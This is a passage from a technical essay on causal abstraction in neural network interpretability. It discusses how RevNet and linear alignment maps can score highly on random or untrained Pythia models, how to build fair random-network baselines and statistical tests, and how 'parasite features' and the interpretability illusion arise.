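|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Juana, Kristi | Kristi | ABBA | Juana |
| Source | Peter, Maria | Peter | ABAB | Maria |
| Base with the source's order | Juana, Kristi | Kristi | ABAB | Kristi |

"Kristi" is not the ordinary answer for either text, and it is an odd continuation of the base text because Kristi would be giving the mango to herself. To match the algorithm, the swap has to make the network produce an answer that a good language model normally wouldn't.

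The models come from Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same 300-billion-token collection of mostly English text. Sutter and colleagues used the versions with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and intervened at the middle layer, which is layer 12 in the largest. They assigned half of the latent variables to the order of the names and trained each map for two epochs on a million interventions.

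### Results by model size

Only the 160M and 410M models learned the task. The researchers could still align the algorithm with models of all four sizes by using RevNets. IIA was perfect for every model with random weights, but it was lower for the 31M and 70M models after training.

A model's failure at the task doesn't prevent alignment here, because the failure constrains the map only where nothing is swapped. But the map for a random model has to do a lot of the computation, because the model's weights don't encode that "Juana" is a name or that a giver and a recipient are usually different people. The RevNet has to compute the order of the names in the source and identify the names in the base. Its inverse then has to find a hidden state from which the random later layers give the right name the higher score.

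The order is probably the hardest part to recover. Attention heads with random weights tend to spread their attention fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the last token contains something close to an average over the text, and an average doesn't depend on order. "Juana, Kristi, Juana" is ABAB and "Kristi, Juana, Juana" is ABBA, but both contain the same names equally often. The two hidden states still differ because position affects attention a little and each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The RevNet has to detect and amplify that difference.

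### Why training might lower the score

Sutter and colleagues suggest that the trained 31M and 70M models scored lower because of saturation, a decline in performance that can occur in small language models late in training. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot documented saturation in the Pythia models in *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024). For example, the 160M model correctly answered 79.6% of the questions on a science test at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last.

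They trace the decline to the softmax bottleneck in the model's last step. When they limited the rank of this step in larger models, performance started to suffer below a rank of about 1,000, whatever the model's size. Small models have fewer than 1,000 coordinates in their hidden vectors, so they always operate under such a limit. Late in training, their last-layer vectors become highly anisotropic, which means that they point in similar directions. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of hidden vectors in a set H:

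$$\mathcal{A}(H) = \frac{1}{|H|^2 - |H|}\sum_{i \neq j} \frac{h_i^{\top} h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

If this value is close to 1, the vectors differ mainly in length, and only small differences in direction distinguish one text from another. Sutter and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder for a RevNet to extract the relevant information.

Two facts count against this as a full explanation. First, Godey and colleagues found strong last-layer anisotropy in all the Pythia models with 160M parameters or fewer, but Sutter and colleagues report reduced alignment only for the 31M and 70M models. Second, the anisotropy that separates small models from large ones is in the last layer, whereas the interventions were in the middle. Last-layer anisotropy could still affect the results of those interventions, because every recombined state passes through the last layer before it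 affects the output.

The explanation would be easy to test because the intermediate checkpoints are public. Anisotropy rises abruptly around the point where performance starts to fall, so if saturation is the cause, a RevNet should fit the 31M and 70M models well just before that point and worse just after it.

### The 410M model in the course of training

Pythia's checkpoints include the random starting weights, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Sutter and colleagues used them to follow the 410M model through its training. It began to acquire the task around step 3,000, after about 2% of its training. They tried four RevNets of different depths, each with a hidden width of 64, and an orthogonal map:

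| Alignment map | IIA during the model's training |
|---|---|
| 8-layer RevNet | near perfect at every checkpoint, including random weights |
| 4-layer RevNet | mostly near perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| 1- and 2-layer RevNets | perfect only later in training |
| Orthogonal | similar trend to the model's own accuracy, close to perfect only at the end |

The 8-layer RevNet's score therefore doesn't help show when the model learned the task, but the simpler maps' scores do, as they did for the equality network.

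The timing of the model's own progress fits other evidence about Pythia. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that several kinds of specialised attention head emerge in these models between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. These include name-mover heads, which copy a name from the text to the output. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 Small uses such heads for this task.

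Sutter and colleagues suggest that the dip at step 1,000 may occur because the model then relies too heavily on unigram statistics, the overall frequencies of individual tokens. A model that mostly predicts frequent tokens makes little use of context, so changes in its hidden state have little effect on its output, and the map has to make larger or more precise changes. The 8-layer RevNet's near-perfect score means that hidden states leading to the right names still existed.

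van der Wal and colleagues report a pattern that fits this suggestion. They compared models that differed only in their random seeds and found that the models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed most around step 1,000. Agreement later fell to a moderate level. They suspect that all the models start out choosing the same incorrect default answer. But much else changes around step 1,000, including the formation of heads that copy repeated sequences, and nobody has tested which change causes the dip.

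The scores of the orthogonal maps are harder to interpret. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to conclude that the model encodes the order of the names linearly, because the scores follow the model's accuracy, but they say they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear maps' IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. At those checkpoints, the network gave the required name after a swap more often than it gave the correct name without one. The researchers take this to imply that a linear map may also "learn the task". This is possible because the map is trained on the algorithm's answers to a million interventions.

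RevNets' advantage must come from the kind of function they can compute, not from their number of trainable parameters. The 410M model's hidden state has 1,024 coordinates per token. If each of the small networks inside a RevNet has one hidden layer, one RevNet layer has about 132,000 parameters and eight have about 1.06 million. For an orthogonal map, the result of a swap depends only on which 512-dimensional subspace the map selects, and choosing one takes 512 × 512 numbers, or about 262,000. A single-layer RevNet thus has about half as many adjustable numbers as the orthogonal map, yet on the fully trained model it reached perfect IIA, while the orthogonal map only came close.

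### Slow searches and two exceptional runs

To find these maps for the 31M and 70M models, Sutter and colleagues had to use 64-bit numbers and a learning rate ten times higher than for the larger models. They describe these changes as crucial for convergence but do not explain why the extra precision helped. Perhaps the differences the map has to magnify are small enough for rounding errors to matter.

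On the 31M model with random weights, the map's training loss hardly moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000, then dropped suddenly. The researchers call this grokking, though the term usually describes a network that generalises long after it has fitted its training data, and here the training loss itself fell late. The run lasted about 7,800 steps (two epochs of a million interventions, in batches of 256), so the drop came in the last quarter. If the researchers had stopped at step 6,000, they would have reported that the algorithm did not fit this network.

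They also repeated part of the experiment on five more versions of the 410M model, seeds 1 to 5 from the PolyPythias collection, which differ in their random starting weights and in how the training data were shuffled into batches. Three gave the same results as before. Seed 4 never learned the task, and seed 3 learned it, but even a RevNet could not align it well with the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues think the failure on seed 3 was mainly due to poor training of the alignment map. Limited computing resources kept them from tuning the training settings extensively. Their language-model experiments took about 30 hours in total on one A100 graphics processor.

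However, the network itself may be part of the reason. PolyPythias contains 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes, and van der Wal and colleagues identified only two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. Both runs had spikes in training loss and drops in performance. Seed 4 ended up much worse than seed 3 on standard tests, which fits its failure to learn the task.

In both runs, the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches different directions, changed abruptly when performance dropped. Van der Wal and colleagues compare this to the degeneration that Godey and colleagues found in small models. The trained networks that resisted alignment may therefore have something in common, although the 160M model also saturates and Sutter and colleagues report no problem aligning it. The match could also be a coincidence. Seed 4's failure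 needs no further explanation, and if one of the other four seeds failed at random, it would be the remaining outlier one time in four.

### Names that the map has not seen

In the main experiment, the training and test data shared no sentences but could share names. If the dataset had 100 names, for example, they would form 9,900 ordered pairs, or 19,800 combinations of a pair with an order. A million training interventions would use each combination about 50 times as a base and 50 times as a source. A test sentence would then be new only in details such as the mango or the bar, which don't affect the answer.

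Sutter and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the 410M model, in which the names in the evaluation data were completely different from those in the training data:

| 410M model | RevNet | Orthogonal map |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | no alignment found | no alignment found |
| Fully trained | perfect IIA | reasonably high IIA |

In the experiment with different seeds, a RevNet with the same settings had aligned random models of this size when the names overlapped, so the RevNet is unlikely to have failed here because it was too small. The researchers describe the result as a failure to generalise and suggest that IIA on the random network may depend critically on the overlap between the names in training and evaluation.

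On the random network, the RevNet map had probably learned how each name in the training data appears in that particular network's hidden state, and which hidden states make the later layers favour that name. It could not just have memorised whole sentences, since it also worked on new ones.

Such a dictionary is useless for a new name. In a random network, every token has its own random embedding, so the vector for "Juana" is no more similar to the vector for "Kristi" than to that for "mango". A map that has learned to recognise 50 names therefore can't recognise a 51st, or identify which hidden state would make the later layers output it.

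The new names appeared in the trained network's training data but not in the alignment map's, and the network probably represents them similarly to other names. If the network has name-mover heads, it can also copy a name from the text to the output without the map. The map then only needs to change the information about order, and what it has learned from some names can carry over to others.

This is compatible with the result for the random equality network, where a RevNet scored over 80% on vectors it had never seen. The training and test vectors in that experiment came from the same range of numbers, and 1,280,000 interventions covered the range fairly well, so the map could treat a new vector like similar ones from its training. A random language model does not represent a new name similarly to the names in the map's training data. A closer equivalent for the equality task would be to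 test the map on vectors from a range left out of its training data.

Sutter and colleagues state in their abstract that their maps reach 100% IIA on randomly initialised language models. This holds for new sentences with familiar names but not, at least on the 410M model, for new names. An experimenter who held out only some of the sentences for testing would have found the same perfect score on random and trained networks, while holding out some of the names would have revealed a large difference between them.

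The theorem still holds, since it guarantees only that a suitable map exists. For the random network, a single map exists that works for both sets of names, and the main experiment came close to finding one by training on names from the whole dataset. The second test limits the claim that researchers can learn such maps from part of the data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial role in causal abstraction analysis.

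Success on new names is still weaker evidence than it may appear. A trained model might represent all names in a similar way without being able to choose the right one. A RevNet could then compute the order of the names itself, and its method might well work on new names too. The trained 70M model would be a good test of this, because it learned from the same text as the larger models but fails the task. If a RevNet trained on some names also worked for others on that model, a network could pass the test without being able to do the task.

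## What a comparison with a random network can show

A random network has learned nothing, so if it reaches the same score as a trained network, that score cannot be evidence that the trained network has learned the algorithm. The RevNet succeeded with new names on the trained 410M model but not on the random one, so by this reasoning its success must depend on something that training added.

A score supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a search reaches 95% IIA on nearly every network that has learned the algorithm and on one in 20 random networks. A score of 95% is then about 20 times as probable for a network that has learned the algorithm as for a random one. If the search also reaches 95% on nearly every random network, the score is about equally probable in both cases and is not evidence for either.

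### Random networks in earlier work

Researchers in other areas of interpretability made such comparisons first. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter for an answer, could still look plausible. Around the same time, other groups trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from hidden states, and recovered linguistic information from random networks with surprisingly high accuracy.

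In causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues used random networks in 2023 to check distributed alignment search, and found that rotations beat chance only when the hidden layer was very wide. Sutter and colleagues cite another case of above-chance scores on random models, from CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of linguistic tasks by Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts. Arora and colleagues also used the control task, a related check from research on probes that measures how well a method can memorise arbitrary labels. *Interpretability at Scale*, the 2023 study of the language model Alpaca, had already raised the concern that a search might add information to a network instead of finding it there.

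When random networks score above chance, their score is the baseline for judging a trained network. If chance is 50% and random networks reach 80%, a trained network's 85% is only 5 points above what the search for an alignment map can achieve on an untrained network.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

The largest recent comparison of this kind concerns sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs a model's hidden states from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept the model has learned.

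In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens and allowed 32 active features at a time. They compared the trained models with three random versions: the model's own starting weights, weights redrawn to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix, and the same redrawn weights combined with the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each token, even when the same token recurred.

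To score a feature, a language model described the text on which the feature was active, then used that description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate it. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, so a check on a small model may give false confidence about a large one.

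Features in random models tended to respond to only one token or a few at every layer, while those in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The description score did not reflect this difference because a feature that responds only to "mango", for example, is very easy to describe. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports very low similarity between the features of a trained and a randomised Pythia-70M, even at the same layer.

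Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders have captured what trained models learn. They also point out that the autoencoders may be describing the random networks correctly. Text already has sparse structure, since any given word is rare, and random layers may preserve or even strengthen that structure. Similarly, a RevNet alignment map that reads the order of the names from a random Pythia model has found information that is there, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network uses this information to choose a name.

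### Interpretability findings as statistical tests

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation even though the system is known to contain no relevant mechanism. It proposes testing each finding against a set of random networks.

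The experimenter runs the same analysis on the network of interest and on B random networks. If k of the random networks score at least as high as the network of interest, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

If the trained network's score came from the same distribution as the random networks' scores, p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. Adding 1 to both numbers makes this guarantee hold for any B, but it also means p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). With 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none matches the trained network, and 2/21, or about 0.095, if one does. With the six random 410M models that Sutter and colleagues tested, p could not have been below 1/7, or about 0.14.

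The paper demonstrates the test on probes, with 100 random networks per experiment:

| Property and model | What was random | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | whole model | every trained layer beats guessing, none beats the random networks |
| Parts of speech, BERT | whole model | only the middle layers beat the random networks |
| Location of places, Pythia-160M | all layers except the embeddings | the final layers beat the random networks |

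Many words usually belong to one part of speech, so a probe that can recognise the word can often guess the answer, even after several random layers. In the third experiment, a probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved it. Guessing would have been a misleading baseline in all three experiments, because a probe can beat it using information that the network's input already contains.

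The same test works for alignment maps, with IIA on held-out interventions as the score. Searching several layers raises the salmon problem again, because one of them may score well by luck. If an experimenter tests 24 layers separately and divides the 5% threshold by 24, no result can pass with fewer than 479 random networks. If the experimenter instead compares the trained network's best score across all layers with each random network's best score, twenty random networks are enough. Random networks are easy to generate, but each needs its own search for an alignment map.

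### Making the comparison fair

The two networks should have the same architecture, and the experimenter should use the same layer, number of latent variables and family of maps for both. Search effort matters just as much. For example, stopping the search early on the random 31M model would have produced a baseline that was far too low. Identical settings don't guarantee equal effort, because hidden states in a random network can have a very different scale and may need a different learning rate. Allowing each network the same number of tuning attempts is fairer.

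Restarts can also create a gap between the scores of trained and random networks. The highest of ten scores is usually well above the average, so comparing the best of ten runs on a trained network with a single run on a random one favours the trained network. Running ten searches on one random network measures how much scores vary between searches, but measuring how much they vary with the random weights requires several random networks.

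How the data is split into training and test sets can determine the result, as it did for the names, so an experimenter should hold out whatever the claim is supposed to generalise over.

Interventions that leave the algorithm's answer unchanged favour the trained network too. Suppose a task has 12 possible answers, such as the months, and 30% of the interventions don't change the answer. A swap that has no effect on the network's output scores 30% if the network solves the task and about 8% if it guesses. This 22-point gap reflects only the ability to do the task. Reporting the score separately for interventions that change the answer removes this advantage.

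The number of test interventions is rarely the main source of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to put confidence intervals on scores such as IIA. For n independently drawn interventions, the measured score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 interventions and 95% confidence, this is 1.4 points. The interval covers only the sampling of interventions for one map and one network, so it leaves out the variation between searches and between random networks. It also assumes that the experimenter fixed n in advance. Asiaee provides wider intervals for experimenters who check the score as it comes in and stop when they are satisfied.

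### Which random network to use

There are several ways to make a comparison network, and they remove different things:

| Comparison network | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | the network's own starting weights | What did this training run add? |
| Fresh initialisation | the architecture and the usual starting scale | How high do untrained networks score in general? |
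| Redrawn weights with matched mean and variance | the trained scale of each matrix | Is the scale of the weights enough? |
| Shuffled weights | every trained value, but in a random position | Are the values enough without their arrangement? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | what the model learned about single tokens | Do the other layers add anything? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | what the model learned before it could do the task | Did the score rise along with the ability? |

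The first checkpoint is only one network, so a statistical test also needs fresh initialisations. Their scale can matter because training changes the size of the weights, which changes the size of the activations in later layers. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, networks with random weights redrawn at the trained model's scale were closer to the trained model than the network it started from. Comparing the trained model only with its starting weights would have made training look more important.

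The test with new names would be more informative if it included a model with trained embeddings and all other layers random, because trained embeddings, unlike random ones, probably make names similar to one another. If a RevNet succeeded on new names in that model, the embeddings would be enough to explain its success on the fully trained model.

A comparison can also fail to test anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the hidden states among the possible comparisons. Suppose an experimenter rotates a layer's hidden states and reverses the rotation before the next layer. This would scramble any variables stored in individual neurons, so it is a useful check on a search through neurons. But an orthogonal alignment map can undo the rotation, so its best possible score would stay the same.

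### When subtracting the scores fails

The simplest summary is the trained network's score minus the random network's. This works reasonably well if the random network scores near chance, as the random 410M model did with new names. It fails if both networks score 100%, as the trained and random versions of the 160M and 410M models did with familiar names. The difference is then zero and the p-value is 1, even though training had taught both models to do the task.

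A simplified model shows why. Suppose an intervention succeeds if either the network's own structure or the computation in the alignment map is sufficient. Let n be the share of interventions for which the network is sufficient and m the share for which the map is, and assume that the two are independent. A random network scores m, and a trained one scores

$$n + m - nm$$

so the difference is n(1 − m). For a network with n = 0.8, this is 0.8 if the map contributes nothing, 0.4 if the map alone gets half of the interventions right, and zero if it gets them all right. Dividing the difference by 1 − m would recover n, except in the last case, where the scores contain no information about n at all. The experimenter then has to make the test harder, for instance with a smaller map, fewer training interventions or new names.

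The random network can also score higher than the trained one, as it did for Pythia 31M and 70M. Subtraction then gives a negative number, which cannot be an amount of algorithm learned. The simplified model fails here because it assumes the map contributes equally to both networks. If training makes hidden states harder for a RevNet to distinguish, the map's contribution, m, is lower for the trained network.

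*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, contains a similar case. Autoencoders for the trained Pythia-1B did better on most measures that use labelled data, but those for a random version scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a concept's features affects the probe for that concept. Probes on the random model are less accurate to begin with (84% compared with 94% for the trained model in another of the tests), so *SAEBench* warns that comparing the perturbation scores directly may be misleading.

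### Why a positive gap does not prove implementation

A trained network can outperform random ones without using the algorithm, because training also changes how easily a map can separate hidden states. In the equality network, training moved the hidden states of inputs with different truth values far apart, relative to the distance between those with the same truth values. This makes them easier for a map to separate, whether or not the later layers combine the truth values as the algorithm requires. The later layers of a trained network may also respond more strongly to changes in the hidden state, which would give gradient descent a clearer signal.

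In the distributive law experiment, the And-Or algorithm scored 0.75 with orthogonal maps on a network that Sutter and colleagues had trained to use And-Or-And. If random networks scored 0.5 with the same maps, And-Or would have a misleading 25-point advantage over the baseline, which could easily pass the statistical test with 20 random networks. To test whether a network uses one algorithm rather than a rival, a better comparison is a network trained to use the rival. Interchange intervention training can produce such networks for small tasks, but nobody knows all the rival algorithms for a large language model.

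*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such false findings "a low bar" for this reason. Comparing a trained network with a random one tests the hypothesis that the trained network learned nothing relevant. If that hypothesis is rejected, the network could still have learned a different algorithm from the one proposed.

### Information, reachable outputs and the algorithm

Three things can contribute to a perfect score on a random network: the hidden states may contain the necessary information about the input, some hidden states may lead to each required output, and the network may connect the two in the way the algorithm does. A random transformer almost surely gives different inputs different hidden states, and the scores on random Pythia models imply that some hidden states lead to the right names. A strong alignment map can supply the connection itself.

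Random networks rarely contain the algorithm, but on tiny tasks they can. Some of the explanations Méloux and colleagues found for untrained logic-gate networks may have been correct. A high score on a random network therefore shows that such a score doesn't require training. If the network can't do the task, it also shows that the score doesn't require the algorithm.

The baseline measures how well a particular search does with both the information in the hidden state and the outputs reachable from it. An experimenter could separate the two by randomising only part of the network. Randomising the layers before the intervention removes whatever the network learned about encoding the input, and randomising the layers after it removes whatever the network learned about turning a hidden state into an answer. If the two-equalities algorithm still scored 100% with random later layers, the score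 could not be evidence that the trained later layers compare the two equalities, which is half of the claim that the network implements the algorithm.

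## Spurious alignments found with linear maps

One response to the theorem is to allow only linear alignment maps. Sutter and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this restriction avoids the problem, and it does rule out the lookup table used in their proof. But *Parasite Features* (2026), by the same four researchers and four others, shows that linear maps can also make a network appear to implement an algorithm it does not use.

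### What a linear swap can do

A lookup table needs a separate destination for every pair of base and source. If the map is linear and the experimenter swaps one latent variable, the new hidden state is always

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \langle r,\; h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\rangle\, w$$

Here r is the row of the map's matrix that computes the swapped latent variable, w is the column of the inverse matrix that maps this variable back to activations, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The swap computes a single number from the difference between the two states and moves the base state along w in proportion to that number.

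In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama-3.1-8B, r and w together have 8,190 adjustable numbers. A lookup table for 1,000 prompts has 999,000 free entries, so a linear map cannot fill it with arbitrary answers.

However, an algorithm whose only variable has two values may not need a lookup table. Invertibility requires the inner product of r and w to be 1, but the two vectors can otherwise be chosen freely. The map can therefore read along one direction and write along another, even if the network never connects them. Rotations allow less freedom because r and w must be the same vector.

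### Joining two unrelated directions

Sutter and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. A language model that has learned English subject-verb agreement continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". At some layer, moving the hidden state in a certain direction makes the next verb plural. They then imagine adding a neuron to this layer whose activation is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it never affects the model's outputs.

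The algorithm being tested is deliberately absurd. Its only variable is the subject's gender, and it outputs "is" for a man and "are" for a woman.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, the inert one and one that controls the verb. The network outputs "are" if the second activation is positive and "is" if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so the hidden state is (−1, −1) for "man" and (1, −1) for "woman". Suppose the alignment map's first latent variable is the first activation, and its second latent variable is the second activation minus the first. The latent variables are then (−1, 0) for "man" and (1, −2) for "woman". The inverse map adds the two latent variables to recover the second activation.

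| Base | Source | Latent variables after the swap | Hidden state | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | are | are |
| woman | man | (−1, −2) | (−1, −3) | is | is |
| man | man | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | is | is |
| woman | woman | (1, −2) | (1, −1) | is | are |

The swap overwrites only the inert neuron, but the inverse map adds the same change to the neuron that controls the verb. The alignment map thus supplies a connection from gender to verb number that the network lacks. The last row fails under any map, because the swap changes nothing there and the network does not follow the algorithm by itself.

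A rotation can make the same connection by swapping along a direction at 45 degrees to both neurons. This moves each neuron by half the difference in gender values. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the state lands on (0, 0), on the border between "is" and "are". If the inert neuron's values were −3 and 3, the state would land on (0, 2) and the network would output "are". A rotation therefore works only if the gender signal is strong, whereas a general linear map can amplify a weak one.

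### The theorem for linear maps

Sutter and colleagues call the direction that separates the inputs the discriminative direction and the one that controls the output the steering direction. If the two are causally independent in the network, a latent variable that joins them is a parasite feature. Their theorem concerns algorithms with one two-valued variable. It states that some invertible linear map aligns such an algorithm with the network under three conditions:

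- *Steerability*: if a state lies above a threshold δ_steer along the steering direction, the network gives the algorithm's answer for the value 1. If it lies below −δ_steer, the network gives the answer for the value 0.
- *Discrimination*: along the discriminative direction, all inputs with the value 1 lie above a threshold δ_disc, and all inputs with the value 0 lie below −δ_disc.
- *Sufficient separation*: the two directions are not parallel, and

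$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}}$$

In this inequality, ε_gap is the smallest distance between an unintervened state and a steering threshold, and ε_max is the largest distance of an unintervened state from zero along the steering direction. ε_spread is the largest difference, along the discriminative direction, between two inputs with the same value.

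The inequality guarantees that a suitable amplification factor exists. A swap between inputs with different values must move the state past the far threshold, so the factor must be larger than the right-hand side. A swap between inputs with the same value must not move the state across a threshold, so the factor must be smaller than the left-hand side. In the example, if the gender neuron's values range from 0.9 to 1.1 in magnitude and the thresholds are 0.8 for discrimination and 0.2 for steering, the left-hand side is 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the right-hand side is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. Any factor between 0.75 and 4 works, and the map in the table uses 1.

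A second theorem covers rotations and has stricter conditions, because rotations cannot amplify. It requires δ_disc to be larger than ε_max + δ_steer, and it limits how much inputs with the same value may vary along both directions. (The published proof swaps along the difference of the two directions, which pushes states the wrong way. Their sum works under the same conditions.)

Both proofs also require the network's ordinary outputs to match the algorithm's, a condition that the theorems do not list. For inputs with the same value of the variable, the proofs show only that the swap preserves the network's output, so the result is correct only if that output already matched the algorithm's. The last row of the table violates this condition. If the outputs do match and every state lies beyond a steering threshold, the steering direction already separates the inputs by the variable's value,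 and swapping along it alone would succeed. So for algorithms that fit the network's ordinary outputs, the risk of a spurious alignment comes from states between the two thresholds, where something other than the steering direction determines the answer.

### Subject gender and verb number in Pythia-1b

One experiment tested the absurd algorithm on Pythia-1b, which handles both gender and number agreement well. It used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, which rotates the whole hidden state and then applies an invertible 2-by-2 matrix to only the first two coordinates. The experimenter then swaps only the first coordinate.

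In practice, the matrix stretched the plane along two perpendicular axes, which is enough for amplification. Suppose it stretches the discriminative direction k times as much as the steering direction, and the swapped coordinate lies halfway between them. A difference of 1 along the discriminative direction then causes a shift of k/2 along the steering direction. A rotation has k = 1, which gives the factor of one half in the example.

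They trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others, intervening at the last token of the subject. Their score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a swap raises the probability of the intended verb form relative to the original one. They used this score instead of counting correct answers because many verbs can continue a sentence. Rotations had some effect on Pythia-1b, but the combined map did clearly better.

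In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.03 with a rotation and 2.83 with the combined map, which correspond to factors of about 8 and 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the best scores were 2.53 with a rotation and 2.46 with the combined map, so the rotation did just as well. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether rotations also find parasite features there. Parasite features seem the most likely explanation, since gender should not control the verb's number in English. These scores do not guarantee that the intended verb became the more probable one.

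To see what the map had learned, they moved prompts to points across its two-dimensional plane and recorded how the output changed. In this intervention landscape, masculine and feminine subjects were separated along one diagonal, and singular and plural outputs along the other. They then trained the same kind of map on actual subject-verb number agreement, where a plural subject should give a plural verb. In that case, the prompts already lay in the region of the plane that produces their verb form, and one direction could separate both the subjects and the outputs.

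### The carried one in Llama 3.1 8B

The hypothesis that gender controls verb number is implausible, but the second experiment concerns a plausible one. When a model adds two-digit numbers, it might compute whether the ones digits sum to more than 9 and, if so, carry a one to the tens. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the first sum is the base and its carry is replaced with the second's, the answer should become 81.

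Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but earlier work using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in the model. The combined map succeeded, most clearly at layer 20. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the model has a carry variable in a form that rotations miss.

The landscape suggests that the model does not read the carry from this plane. Sums with and without a carry occupied separate places, but both lay in a region where moving the state did not change the output. If the model read the carry from this plane, moving a sum without a carry to where the sums with a carry lay should have added 10 to its answer. The answer changed by 10 only when the state moved away from both groups, along the other diagonal.

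The researchers also trained maps to make the same carry variable change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. Every map reached at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible algorithm for addition adds 7 when there is a carry, so finding a map that changes the answer by 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry variable.

Finally, they removed the map's two-dimensional plane from the hidden state at layer 20 and let the model continue:

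| Intervention at layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| Remove the plane found by the map | 98.8% |
| Remove a random plane (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

If the model relied on this plane for the carry, removing it should have caused many wrong sums. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing components, so the small drop does not fully prove that the plane is unused. The drop is also about two and a half times the variation between random planes, so the plane may play a minor role. The experiment does not rule out a carry variable elsewhere in the model or in non-linear form.

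A parasite feature can still work on new test data. In another experiment on Llama, the researchers trained a map to make the topic of a review, entertainment or food, control whether the model called it positive or negative. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that were not in the map's training data. Swapping between topics still made the intended label about 37 times as probable relative to the other one. Such a map generalises because the model already represents new food words like those in the map's training data. A comparison with a random network would probably not reveal the problem either, since training the model produces both the directions that the map joins.

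### The earlier interpretability illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described a similar failure, which it calls an interpretability illusion. The illusion arises when a subspace combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but cannot affect the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but does not vary with the input.

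The smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third, so the third neuron carries the signal. But swapping in the source input's value along the direction halfway between the first two neurons also makes the network output the source input. With base input 1 and source input 5, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

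They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing between two names. Inside an MLP block, the last weight matrix discards everything in its null space, the set of directions that it maps to zero. In the block they studied, this covers at least 2,304 of 3,072 dimensions. Using distributed alignment search, they found one direction in the MLP at layer 8 and another in the residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output. They measured by how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name:

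| What they swapped | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same without its null-space part | 13.5% |
| All the MLP's activations | −8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same without the part that the name-moving heads ignore | 127.5% |

A reduction above 100% means the model now favors the other name on average. The direction in the MLP depends mostly on a part that the network discards, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect does not require anything the MLP learned. They advised researchers to search in the residual stream instead, where Sutter and colleagues later found their parasite features.

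Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that the inputs determine how hidden states vary, and that this variation usually extends into the null space of later weights. A faithful direction can therefore also have a large component in that null space.

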